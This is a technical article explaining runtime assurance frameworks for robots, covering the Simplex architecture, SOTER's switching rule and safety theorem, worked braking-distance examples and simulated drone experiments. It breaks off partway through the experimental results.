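# Runtime assurance frameworks for robot software

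## Robot software and the idea of a trusted fallback

Runtime assurance (RTA) lets a machine use a control program that nobody has proved safe. A small piece of switching logic monitors the machine and hands control to a second, simpler program before the machine can break a stated safety rule. The idea dates from the 1990s, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, robots and other computer-controlled machines. In the late 2010s researchers began to package it as programming frameworks for robots. The developer declares the two programs and the safety rule, and the framework supplies the switching. Developers need these frameworks because of how robot software fits together and because parts of it cannot be proved safe.

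### A drone's software as a chain

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which introduced one of these frameworks, uses the example of a drone that patrols a city. In the drone's software, a task planner picks the next place to visit. A motion planner turns that destination into a list of waypoints, and the path between them must avoid every building. A motion controller takes the next waypoint and computes the low-level commands that keep the drone close to the planned path. A state estimator uses noisy sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and velocity.

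The drone must never hit an obstacle or crash because its battery is empty. Desai and colleagues simplified the setting to a city where nothing moves, there is no wind, and the developers have a map of every obstacle. Even then, proving some parts of the software chain safe before flight was impractical.

The drone's motion planner is hard to prove safe. It solves an optimisation problem or runs a search in flight, usually with a third-party library, so a proof would have to cover a large body of outside code. Motion controllers are no easier to verify. Some come from the autopilot's maker, who tuned them for performance on an approximate model of the drone's physics. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and the resulting neural networks usually have no safety guarantee. Testing cannot replace a proof because there are far too many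 situations to try. The parts also run concurrently, so the order in which events arrive can change the drone's behaviour from one flight to the next.

Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimator's output is accurate within known bounds. Every later safety check depends on this assumption because each check starts from the estimated state.

Unverified components are worth keeping in robot software because they work very well most of the time. When Desai and colleagues flew a drone around four points using the standard controllers of PX4, an open-source autopilot, it overshot at speed and some of its paths ran into obstacles. A learned controller flying a figure of eight tracked the loop closely on some runs and strayed dangerously on others. Both were usable for most of the mission. Banning such controllers gives up their performance everywhere to prevent a few bad manoeuvres, but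 a developer who trusts them will eventually lose a drone.

### Nodes, topics, services and actions

Robot software is usually built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source collection of libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A ROS program consists of nodes, each with its own task, that exchange messages over named streams called topics.

SOTER's language is based on this model. In its sample motion controller, the node `MotionPrimitive` reads the drone's position from the topic `localPosition` and the next waypoint from `targetWaypoint` every 10 milliseconds. It then computes a command and publishes it on a third topic, `controlAction`. The node's code does not refer to the planner that produced the waypoint or to whatever receives the command. In ROS, a second node that published on `targetWaypoint` would also steer the drone.

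The ROS documentation page *Topics* describes the anonymity of publishers and subscribers as a benefit because developers can swap either one without changing the rest of the system. A recorder can join a topic and log everything on it without interrupting the flow of data. A safety monitor can likewise listen to almost anything without changes to the robot's code, but it can't stop a bad command from reaching the motors just by listening.

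Topics suit continuous data, while ROS services suit single exchanges in which one node sends a request and another returns a response. Actions are for longer tasks. ROS's *Understanding actions* gives the example of navigation, in which a client sends a goal and the robot reports its progress, then returns a result when it arrives. The client can cancel an action while it is running, but not a service call. On the patrol drone, the task planner could send each surveillance point as an action goal and cancel it when the battery runs low.

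*Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes how ROS 2 differs from ROS 1. ROS 1 nodes found each other through a central name server, which was a single point of failure, and the system had no built-in security. ROS 2 nodes discover each other directly and exchange messages over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an open communication standard already used in military and space systems. Developers can add encryption and access control. They can also run several nodes in one process and replace the executor, which decides when each piece of a node's code runs. ROS 2 can now also use a newer transport, Zenoh, which *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) covers alongside DDS.

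Support for ROS 1 ended on 31 May 2025, as Scott (2024) had announced in *Upcoming ROS 1 End of Life*. Research code for ROS 1 now depends on a platform that its developers no longer maintain. The newest ROS 2 release has support until May 2031, according to Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* (May 2026).

Components in ROS 2 still exchange messages asynchronously, each at its own rate, and Macenski and colleagues concede that this can make deterministic execution harder to achieve. This difficulty matters a great deal for safety mechanisms that have to act within a fixed time.

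### The Simplex pattern

The standard remedy for a controller that nobody can verify is the Simplex architecture, which predates ROS. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", but the design is older than that. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) called it twenty years old in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*.

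Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle using two sorting programs: a slow but formally verified bubble sort and a much faster program that has proved too hard to verify. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the list but not add, delete or alter items. If it finishes before a timer expires, a checker goes through the list once, and the result is accepted if it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the bubble sort sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does, and there is a limit on how long it can take. Sha adds that a human could take the place of the fast program.

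A robot's software is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a single motor command is correct. Sha instead proposes checking a weaker condition, that carrying out the command would leave the robot in a state from which the simple controller can recover. The system accepts a command that meets this condition, even if the command is incorrect, and rejects it if there is any doubt.

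The pattern needs three components. The advanced controller normally runs the robot and offers high performance, but it is unverified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) includes human pilots in this role, along with neural networks and complex control software. The safe controller, which some papers call the baseline or backup controller, is simpler and trusted, and it can take over from the advanced controller. The decision module, also trusted, checks the robot's state at a fixed interval, the decision period Δ, and selects which controller is in charge.

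Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated, purpose-built software. Its secondary controller derives from the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of flight conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

The decision module has to act before the robot is in danger, because inertia keeps the robot from stopping instantly. A drone heading for a wall at 5 metres per second, with a safe controller that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 2.5 metres to stop. If the decision module runs every tenth of a second, the drone covers another half metre between checks. The module must switch to the safe controller if a check shows the drone is less than 3 metres from the wall, and sooner if the advanced controller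 might be accelerating the drone.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general form of this reasoning. The admissible states are those that satisfy the safety constraints. The recoverable states, or safe set, are the admissible states from which the safe controller can keep the robot in the safe set indefinitely. A drone one metre from the wall at full speed is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the safe controller can no longer prevent a collision. A common switching rule shrinks the safe set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step, and switches to the safe controller as soon as the robot leaves this smaller region.

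This approach moves the burden of proof from the advanced controller to the simpler parts. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple components, that the simple components run on time, and that they work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the decision module execute in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either of them voids the guarantee.

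There is less agreement about how much advance proof the safe controller needs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace a proof beforehand. In one of its case studies, neural network controllers prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

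Desai and colleagues found that most earlier work only switched from the advanced controller to the safe one, which leaves a robot moving slowly on its fallback after the danger has passed. SOTER lets the developer specify when control returns to the advanced controller, and the decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also switches in both directions.

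### Reporting a violation and preventing one

Runtime assurance is closely related to runtime verification, which checks a single execution against a formal property as it runs. For example, a node might subscribe to `localPosition` and log an alert whenever the drone comes within a metre of a building. Even if the node has no influence on the flight, it can still be useful because engineers can read the log afterwards to find the fault.

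Runtime assurance requires more than runtime verification. The monitor has to predict safety violations, because an alert that arrives at the moment of a collision is too late to prevent it. It also needs a safe controller to switch to and the authority to enforce the switch. A delay that would only make a log entry late in a verification tool can lead to the loss of the robot in an assurance system. Many ROS tools began as verification tools, and turning them into assurance systems is largely a matter of giving them control of the topics that carry commands.

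### Why assurance comes in modules

The original Simplex design guards one controller, but the patrol drone has a chain of them. If a developer wraps the entire chain in a single Simplex arrangement, the safe controller has to be a simple, verified substitute for the planner, the motion controller and the battery management all at once, and the decision module has to predict the behaviour of the whole chain. Desai and colleagues consider such a safe controller and decision module difficult or infeasible to design and verify.

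Phan and colleagues point out that if each of *n* components has an advanced and a safe controller, and one global decision module oversees them all, 2ⁿ combinations of controllers could be running. Each combination needs its own calculation of the states from which the robot can recover. With ten components, that makes 1,024 calculations, each over a model of the whole system.

Wrapping a single component is manageable but leaves the others unprotected. A guarded motion controller can keep the drone from hitting walls but does nothing about a battery running down.

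Wrapping every component separately, the obvious compromise, can also fail, as Phan and colleagues explain using a ground rover. When the battery runs low, the rover's mission planner switches to a safe plan of returning to a power station. The rover may run out of energy on the way, because nothing limits how much the advanced navigation controller uses. It can therefore be stranded even when every wrapper works correctly. Separate wrappers also need a statement of what each component may rely on from the others.

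Desai and colleagues object that most earlier applications of runtime assurance gave developers no language support for timing and communication, so reliable switching depended on programmers handling both carefully. PX4's interface to ROS 2 illustrates the care required. In PX4's *ROS 2 Offboard Control Example*, a node publishes a target position every 100 milliseconds, and the drone climbs to 5 metres and hovers. With each target, the node sends a second message to show that it is still running. If these messages stop for longer than a set time, PX4 takes the drone out of external control and lands it or performs some other emergency action.

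According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, a ROS 2 node that keeps up its sign of life but stops sending targets triggers no failsafe. A safe controller whose calculation had frozen while its timer kept running would therefore pass the sign-of-life check. PX4 also cannot tell ROS 2 messages from those of its own internal controllers. The documentation warns of "unexpected, and possibly catastrophic, behaviour" if two controllers write to the same topic, which a careless switch from one to the other can easily cause.

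A monitor can also fail to receive the messages it is meant to check. According to a note in the message package that PX4 provides for ROS 2, PX4 publishes with a "best-effort" delivery setting, and a subscriber with an incompatible setting receives no data. A monitor with this misconfiguration would raise no alarms because it would have no data to check.

SOTER automates much of this work for the developer, who specifies an advanced controller, a safe controller, a decision period and two tests on the robot's state, one for each direction of switching. The compiler checks this declaration against a fixed set of conditions, then generates the decision module and the connecting code. The resulting RTA module guards one component of the chain, and the developer combines several of these modules to protect the whole robot.

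## The runtime assurance module and its safety theorem

SOTER's guarantee is a theorem about a single RTA module. If the module meets a short list of conditions and the robot starts in a safe state, the robot never leaves the safe states, whatever the advanced controller does. The proof has four short cases. Meeting the conditions is harder, because a program that violates the most important ones can still compile and fly the robot.

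### Nodes on a timetable

Desai and colleagues define a SOTER node as a tuple (N, I, O, T, C). N is the node's name, I is the set of topics it reads, and O is the set of topics it publishes on. No topic may be in both I and O. T is a transition relation that links the node's current local state and inputs to its next local state and outputs. C is a calendar of the times t₀, t₁, t₂, … at which the node takes a step. A periodic node takes steps at a constant period, δ(N).

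In the formal model, a step takes no time. The clock does not advance until every node due at that moment has stepped, and then it moves to the next time in any calendar. The model also gives each topic a single current value, although a running SOTER program keeps a separate message buffer for each subscriber.

### What a module contains

An RTA module has six parts:

M = (N_ac, N_sc, N_dm, Δ, φ_safe, φ_safer)

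The first three are the nodes for the advanced controller, the safe controller and the decision module. Δ is the period of the decision module. The published definition attaches Δ to the safe controller at one point, but the conditions that follow use it as the decision module's period. φ_safe is the set of states that the robot must never leave. φ_safer is a stricter subset of φ_safe, and the decision module returns control to the advanced controller only when the robot is in φ_safer.

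For the patrol drone's motion controller, the developer declares the module like this:

```
rtamodule SafeMotionPrimitive =
  { MotionPrimitive, MotionPrimitiveSC, 150,
    PhiSafer_MPr, TTF2D_MPr };
```

The advanced controller, `MotionPrimitive`, steps every 10 milliseconds, and the safe controller, `MotionPrimitiveSC`, steps every 60. Both publish on `controlAction`. Δ is 150 milliseconds.

The last two entries name the developer's two tests on the robot's state. `PhiSafer_MPr` tests whether the state is in φ_safer. `TTF2D_MPr` tests whether the time to failure is at most 2Δ, which means the robot could leave φ_safe within that time. The declaration does not mention φ_safe, which exists only in the code of `TTF2D_MPr`.

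The compiler uses this declaration to generate a decision module that subscribes to every topic either controller reads. This matters for the drone because only the safe controller subscribes to `localVelocity`, and the velocity is needed to calculate a stopping distance. Desai and colleagues assume that the controllers' input topics always carry enough information for the decision.

Both controllers compute continuously, and the decision module sets a flag that determines whose messages reach the output topic. The module itself publishes nothing. The drone's advanced controller can therefore send fifteen commands between two decisions, while the safe controller steps two or three times without effect.

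### The switching rule

The rule uses reachable sets. Reach(s, N_sc, t) contains every state the robot could reach from s within time t with the safe controller in charge. Reach(s, \*, t) contains every state it could reach from s in that time if the controller's output topics could carry any values. Both sets include the starting state.

Every Δ, the decision module reads the current state s and applies two tests:

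- If the safe controller is in charge and s ∈ φ_safer, the advanced controller takes over.
- If the advanced controller is in charge and Reach(s, \*, 2Δ) ⊄ φ_safe, the safe controller takes over.

In all other cases the current controller stays in charge.

The look-ahead is 2Δ because two delays can add up. After the decision module leaves the advanced controller in charge, it does not check again for Δ. If it then switches, the safe controller may not run its next step for up to another Δ, and the advanced controller's last command stays in force until then. The simple estimate of a half-metre allowance for a drone at 5 metres per second covered only the first delay.

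`SafeMotionPrimitive` has a look-ahead of 300 milliseconds. The longest wait its timetable allows is 210 milliseconds (150 until the next decision and 60 until the safe controller's next step), so the module has 90 milliseconds to spare.

### The conditions

Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1a | δ(N_dm) = Δ, δ(N_ac) ≤ Δ, δ(N_sc) ≤ Δ | The decision module steps every Δ, and both controllers step at least that often. |
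| P1b | O(N_ac) = O(N_sc) | Both controllers publish on the same topics. |
| P2a (safety) | Reach(φ_safe, N_sc, ∞) ⊆ φ_safe | From any safe state, the safe controller keeps the robot safe for ever. |
| P2b (liveness) | For every s ∈ φ_safe there is a time T such that Reach(s′, N_sc, Δ) ⊆ φ_safer for every state s′ the robot can be in at time T under N_sc | From any safe state, the safe controller eventually brings the robot into φ_safer and keeps it there for at least Δ. |
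| P3 | Reach(φ_safer, \*, 2Δ) ⊆ φ_safe | From φ_safer, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of φ_safe within 2Δ. |

P2b as stated here differs slightly from the published version, which quantifies over all states reachable *within* time T. That set includes the starting state, so every safe state would already have to be in φ_safer and the condition would be pointless. Desai and colleagues clearly mean the states *at* time T, as their explanation in words shows.

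The Δ in P2b ensures that the decision module detects the recovery. If the robot stayed in φ_safer only briefly, it could enter and leave between two checks, and control would never switch back.

P1b ensures that the safe controller takes over every topic the advanced controller publishes on. Without it, the advanced controller could publish on a topic that the safe controller did not use. After a switch, the advanced controller's last message on that topic would remain in effect indefinitely, with no trusted component to correct it.

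### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 concerns an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every later moment. The invariant has one form for each mode:

- with the safe controller in charge, s ∈ φ_safe;
- with the advanced controller in charge, Reach(s, \*, Δ) ⊆ φ_safe.

The requirement is stricter while the advanced controller is active. The robot must be safe now, and no command may be able to make it unsafe within the next Δ. The invariant requires the robot to be inside φ_safe in both modes, so proving the invariant proves safety. SOTER starts every module with the safe controller active, so the robot only has to begin in φ_safe.

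The proof takes an arbitrary time T at which the decision module runs and shows that the invariant continues to hold until the next decision. It has four cases, which cover everything that can happen at T.

*The safe controller is in control and stays in control.* By P2a, it never takes the robot out of φ_safe.

*Control passes from the safe controller to the advanced one.* The rule allows this only if the state s_T is in φ_safer, so by P3 nothing can take the robot out of φ_safe before T + 2Δ. For any time t between T and T + Δ, every state the robot can reach from s_t within Δ is also reachable from s_T within 2Δ, so Reach(s_t, \*, Δ) ⊆ φ_safe, as the invariant requires. P1a guarantees that the decision module runs again by T + Δ.

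*Control passes from the advanced controller to the safe one.* The look-ahead from s_T has just failed, so the robot could leave φ_safe within 2Δ. But the advanced controller was in charge until now and the invariant held, so the robot can't leave φ_safe within the next Δ. The safe controller takes at least one step in that time (P1a), and the robot stays safe from that step onwards (P2a).

*If the advanced controller is in charge and stays in charge*, the look-ahead check from s_T has passed, so Reach(s_T, \*, 2Δ) ⊆ φ_safe. The earlier argument about any moment between T and T + Δ then applies.

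The proof does not use P2b, so a module that violates it is still safe, but the robot may stay on its safe controller permanently. In Theorem 4.1, Desai and colleagues extend the guarantee of Theorem 3.1 to several modules with separate outputs.

The proof assumes that every node steps exactly when its calendar prescribes, which an ordinary computer does not guarantee. Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ULGEN*, a successor to SOTER from the same research group, with a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to drive forward and stop at a given point. They ran the SOTER version 100 times with different random seeds. The robot always braked in time on a single thread, but failed in 82% of the runs when two threads shared the work.

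Yalcinkaya and colleagues blame unpredictable thread scheduling and a gap in SOTER's formal model, which does not specify the order in which the controllers and the decision module run when they are due at the same instant. The scheduling explanation is more convincing. If the safe controller steps just before the decision module switches to it, it loses one period, which the 2Δ look-ahead already allows for. The look-ahead cannot make up for a thread that runs late by an unknown amount. ULGEN avoids the problem by executing the decision and the chosen controller in a single uninterruptible step.

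### Why the advanced controller can be a black box

The proof assumes nothing about how the advanced controller works. Whenever that controller is in charge, the proof uses Reach(s, \*, ·), which allows for every possible sequence of commands. The theorem therefore applies equally to a neural network, a third-party library or a program that picks commands at random. The proof also does not use the advanced controller's period, although P1a limits it.

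The one remaining assumption is that the set of possible controller outputs is known, since computing a reachable set requires a limit on the commands the motors may receive. If the analysis assumes that the robot can't accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared and the controller issues a command that produces 3, the guarantee no longer holds. Establishing such a limit is much easier than verifying a controller, and for a simple quantity like thrust, a few lines of code can clip any excessive command.

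This generality makes the decision module cautious, because it allows for the worst possible command even when the advanced controller is behaving perfectly. Desai and colleagues note that a developer could instead analyse only the behaviour of the two actual controllers. The result would be more precise, but the developer could no longer treat the advanced controller as a black box.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a less cautious rule. Its monitor takes each command the main controller proposes, predicts the state one time step ahead, and passes the command on if that state is safe. Otherwise it substitutes the backup controller's command. A main controller that proposes to slow down near an obstacle can therefore stay in control, where SOTER would switch to the backup. However, the monitor has to check every command before it reaches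 the motors. SOTER's decision module doesn't read the controllers' outputs, and on the drone it runs only once for every fifteen commands, so checking one command would leave the next fourteen unchecked.

### A robot and a wall

A small example shows what the rule demands in practice. A robot drives straight towards a wall at v = 2 m/s. It can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s² and brake at b = 4 m/s². If it brakes at once, it needs

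v²/2b = 4/8 = 0.5 m

to stop. Let d be its distance from the wall. A suitable φ_safe is the set of all states with d > v²/2b, and the safe controller simply brakes as hard as it can.

P2a holds for this pair. Under full braking, d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/2b shrinks at the same rate, because v falls at the rate b. Their difference stays constant, so a robot that starts with room to stop keeps that room until it has stopped.

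For the switching rule, write ε for the look-ahead time 2Δ. The worst the advanced controller can do in this time is to accelerate fully throughout, which brings the robot closest to the wall and leaves it at the highest speed. The robot covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε, from which it still has to brake. The decision module must therefore switch if

d ≤ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b

With Δ = 0.1 s, ε is 0.2 s. In that time the robot covers 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44 m and reaches 2.4 m/s. It then needs 2.4²/8 = 0.72 m to stop, for a total of 1.16 m.

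With Δ = 0.5 s, ε is 1 s. In that time the robot covers 2 + 1 = 3 m and reaches 4 m/s. It then needs 4²/8 = 2 m to stop. The total is 5 m, ten times the braking distance from 2 m/s. The advanced controller could therefore never drive this robot towards a wall at 2 m/s in a room less than 5 m long.

The margin is justified given the information available to the decision module. Suppose Δ and the safe controller's period are both 0.1 s. At one check the robot is 1.17 m from the wall, so the advanced controller stays in control and accelerates. At the next check the robot is 0.96 m away at 2.2 m/s, and the decision module switches. In the worst case, the safe controller's last cycle came just before the switch, so it can't act for another 0.1 s. By then the robot is 0.73 m away at 2.4 m/s. It needs 0.72 m to stop, so it stops 1 cm from the wall.

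A look-ahead of only one Δ would put the threshold at about 0.82 m. A robot just beyond that distance from the wall would pass the check, accelerate, and be about 0.61 m away at the next check. If the safe controller started braking then, the robot would barely stop in time. If it started a tenth of a second later, the robot would hit the wall at more than 1.6 m/s.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) independently derive the gap that a car must keep from the car in front. They assume that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for a response time ρ and then brakes. Their formula becomes the one above if the front car is stationary and ρ equals 2Δ.

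The other derivation comes with a machine-checked proof. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) models a robot that may always brake, but may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest obstacle exceeds

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where ε is the longest time that the control loop can take to react. This is the same threshold in a different arrangement, and it again gives 1.16 m and 5 m. The proof uses d > v²/2b as its invariant, the same set that serves as φ_safe in the example. The theorem prover KeYmaera, which handles systems that combine software with physical motion, confirmed that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof holds for all values of A, b and ε, and for robots that drive along circular arcs as well as straight lines.

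### A safe set that is too large

The obvious φ_safe for a mobile robot, every state in which it is not touching anything, violates P2a. These states are all admissible, but some are not recoverable. For instance, the example robot cannot stop in time if it is 10 cm from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s.

The switching rule has the same form even when φ_safe is defined wrongly. With d > 0 as φ_safe and Δ = 0.1 s, the decision module still looks 0.2 s ahead and switches before contact. But it switches when the robot is 0.44 m from the wall, and even if the robot brakes immediately, it hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The look-ahead only gives the safe controller time to start acting, so φ_safe must be defined to leave the robot enough distance to stop.

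Desai and colleagues come close to making this mistake. They describe φ_safe for the drone's motion controller as the region that no obstacle occupies. Taken literally, that region includes a drone at full speed just in front of a building. Their battery module is easier to check because they give the formulas. They define φ_safe as a battery charge above zero. A drone high above the city with 1% of its charge is in that set, but it may not have the energy to land, so P2a fails.

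The battery module switches to a landing controller if the current charge, minus the most that any command could use in 2Δ, is below the charge needed to land from the drone's greatest height. In effect, this test uses a stricter φ_safe than the published one, in which the drone always has enough charge to land. The test therefore protects the drone, even though the published φ_safe does not satisfy the published condition.

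One way to find a suitable φ_safe is to start with states that are obviously safe and work backwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls these starting states a backup set. In one of its examples, the backup set contains the allowed states with zero velocity, because a stationary vehicle stays where it is without further input. The developer then adds every state from which the backup controller can reach that set without breaking a constraint. For the robot and the wall, this procedure gives d > v²/2b.

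When obstacles move, a φ_safe that rules out all contact may have no safe controller, because a ground robot cannot guarantee that nobody will ever walk into it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* therefore uses a weaker requirement, passive safety, which requires only that the robot is stationary if a collision happens. The robot must know the obstacles' maximum speed and allow for the distance they can cover while it reacts and brakes. If a person may approach the example robot at 1 m/s, the threshold for Δ = 0.1 s rises from 1.16 m to 1.96 m.

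### A fallback that never hands back control

A safe controller that only brakes satisfies P2a but can fail P2b, as it does for the robot that stopped 1 cm from the wall. The decision module returns control to the advanced controller only when the robot is in φ_safer, and P3 requires that no command could take the robot from there out of φ_safe within 2Δ. A stationary robot that accelerates toward the wall for 0.2 s covers 4 cm and needs another 2 cm to stop, so it must be more than 6 cm from the wall before the advanced controller can resume. Because the safe controller can only brake, the robot will stay 1 cm from the wall until somebody moves it.

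Not every stop ends this way. If the decision module switches at 1.16 m and the brakes come on immediately, the robot stops 0.66 m from the wall, well inside φ_safer. But P2b must hold for every state in φ_safe, including those with barely enough room to stop. A longer decision period makes the problem much worse. With Δ = 0.5 s, a stationary robot needs more than 1.5 m of free space ahead to regain its advanced controller.

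Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a similar rule for cars, which says that a car that has stopped in a dangerous situation must not start driving. This rarely strands anyone on a road, because the car in front eventually drives off. But a robot that stopped too close to a wall would stay stuck, because the wall doesn't move, so the safe controller needs some way to move the robot to a better place. In *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020), the safe controller flies a simulated drone back to the middle of its workspace when it gets too close to one of the four surrounding walls.

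A safe controller that moves the robot is harder to verify than one that stops it. If the example robot reverses away from the wall, φ_safe has to include the obstacles behind it, and P2a has to hold for the whole manoeuvre. Developers who want P2b therefore need a more complicated safe controller. P2b is also difficult to satisfy in the battery module, where the safe controller lands the drone and control returns only when the charge is above 85%. Landing does not recharge the battery, so P2b depends on a charger at the landing site.

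### Choosing Δ and φ_safer

SOTER leaves both choices to the developer. For the example robot at 2 m/s, the switching distance in metres is 0.5 + 6Δ + 6Δ², where Δ is the decision period in seconds. A shorter period always lets the advanced controller go closer to the wall, but the gain shrinks as the switching distance approaches the braking distance of 0.5 m. The decision module must also finish its reachability test within Δ, and the safe controller must run at least once in the same period.

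The right Δ depends on how fast the danger develops. A drone's position changes much faster than its battery charge, so Desai and colleagues gave the battery module a longer decision period than the motion controller's.

The largest φ_safer that P3 permits is the set of all states from which no command can take the robot out of φ_safe within 2Δ. Desai and colleagues chose this set for their drone. It gives the advanced controller as much time in charge as possible, but it also makes the boundary for returning control the same as the boundary for taking it away.

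This can cause rapid switching. Suppose the example robot, with Δ = 0.1 s, is 1.10 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the safe controller takes over and brakes. At the next check the robot is 0.92 m away at 1.6 m/s. That is beyond the 0.86 m threshold for that speed, so the advanced controller gets control back and accelerates. A tenth of a second later the robot is 0.75 m from the wall, and the decision module switches to the safe controller again. The robot stays safe throughout, but its motion is jerky. P3 guarantees the advanced controller only one decision period before the decision module can switch back to the safe controller.

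A smaller φ_safer separates the two boundaries and makes the robot's motion smoother. It also keeps the robot on its slower controller for longer and makes P2b harder to satisfy, since the safe controller has to bring the robot further from danger. Desai and colleagues leave the search for the best values to future work. For ULGEN, which lets the developer set a separate decision interval for each controller, Yalcinkaya and colleagues suggest starting with a decision after every step and a small region for the advanced controller, then gradually lengthening the intervals and enlarging the region.

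Some implementations define Δ as something other than a time. In SOTER on ROS, Shivakumar and colleagues' decision module checks the next Δ waypoints of the drone's plan and switches if one is too close to a wall. In their simulation the drone kept further from the walls with Δ = 2 than with Δ = 1, which matches the theory. But P3 concerns everywhere the drone could go, and this test checks only where the plan sends it. The test won't predict that the advanced controller will overshoot a harmless waypoint and head for the wall. Theorem 3.1 therefore doesn't cover such a module unless there is a separate limit on how far the drone can stray from its plan.

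### What the compiler can check

According to Desai and colleagues, SOTER's compiler checks that each declared module is well-formed. This is easy to believe for P1a and P1b, because the source code contains the periods 10, 60 and 150 and the topics on which the two controllers publish, and the compiler only has to compare them.

The compiler cannot check P2a, P2b and P3, because they depend on how the robot moves. The declaration of `SafeMotionPrimitive` names two functions but includes no mass, maximum thrust or map of the buildings, so the compiler cannot verify that `TTF2D_MPr` computes the right answer. That function takes only the state as its argument, so a developer who changes Δ from 150 to 300 must also make sure that it looks twice as far ahead. Desai and colleagues say they assume that somebody can check P2 and P3, and that the method for doing so is outside the scope of their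 work.

SOTER's formal model does not include physics. A state consists of the nodes' local states, the output flags, the clock and the values on the topics. The environment may write any value to an input topic at any time, so it could report that the drone is a kilometre from a building and, an instant later, inside it. No module could be well-formed under these conditions. The theorem also holds for more restricted environments, so anyone who applies it has to supply a model of the robot's motion, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

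Desai and colleagues used existing tools for the drone, generating its safe controller with FaSTrack. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the method on a quadrotor model with ten state variables. A planner uses a simple model of the vehicle, which makes planning fast. A separate tracking controller follows the plan using a more realistic model, with a guaranteed limit on how far the vehicle can stray from the plan. The limit accounts for the mismatch between the models and for outside disturbances such as wind. If every obstacle is further from the planned path than this limit, the vehicle cannot hit one, which is the kind of guarantee that P2a requires.

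Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) emphasise in the extended version of *FaSTrack* that the limit can be calculated without knowledge of the surroundings. A developer can therefore do this computationally intensive step once for each vehicle and reuse the result in a new city. The comparison with a map of obstacles still has to happen on site.

For the switching test, Desai and colleagues used the Level Set Toolbox to find all the states from which some sequence of commands could make the drone collide within 2Δ. If the developer computes this set before the flight, the decision module only has to test whether the current state is in it. The same calculation gives the largest φ_safer that P3 allows, so P3 holds by construction. P2b still requires a separate argument about the safe controller.

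Reachability analysis remains the bottleneck. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives the amount of computation that reachability-based methods need as one reason to look for simpler switching rules on small real-time computers. It also concludes that any safe switching rule is limited by how well the developer can describe the region from which the fallback can recover. The advanced controller is underused if the described region is too small, and P2a is violated if it is too large.

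ULGEN's developers, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, state more explicitly than SOTER's that the programmer is responsible for meeting the conditions on safety, recovery and the advanced controller's region. ULGEN's compiler enforces some structural rules, such as a separate RTA module for each state of a program, but neither the compiler nor the runtime system enforces these conditions.

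## What SOTER's drone experiments showed

Desai and colleagues published the final version of their SOTER experiments in 2019. They put RTA modules around three components of the patrol drone's software, tested each one, and then flew the whole system in simulation for 104 hours. The drone crashed 34 times, although the theorem guarantees that a well-formed module never leaves its safe states.

### The drone and the simulator

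The drone was a 3DR Iris, a small quadrotor that runs the PX4 autopilot. For the simulations, Desai and colleagues used Gazebo, a robot simulator with a detailed model of the Iris. They ran the drone's real PX4 firmware in it, so only the physics and the sensors were simulated.

Like the patrol example, all the experiments assume stationary obstacles, no wind and trustworthy state estimates. In all but one, the drone has a map. The experiments test switching between controllers, but they can't show how the drone would cope with a gust or a bad position fix.

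All the numbers from the 104-hour run and most of the published plots come from simulation, and the times for the motion-control course probably do too. Desai and colleagues also flew the generated code on a real Iris drone in similar experiments, but they presented those flights mainly as videos. The videos show that the code runs on a drone but don't give a failure rate.

### Motion control

The advanced controller was PX4's own, and the safe controller came from FaSTrack. Desai and colleagues fixed the drone's heading and rate of turn at zero, which reduced the quadrotor model from twelve state variables to ten and made the calculation manageable. The resulting limit on how far the drone can stray from its path was 0.313 metres. Both controllers ran every 10 milliseconds, and Δ was between 50 and 100 milliseconds, shorter than the 150 milliseconds in the sample declaration.

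On the course around four points, the drone took about 10 seconds with only the advanced controller, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with only the safe controller and 14 with the RTA module. The module therefore avoided 10 of the 14 seconds that the safe controller added.

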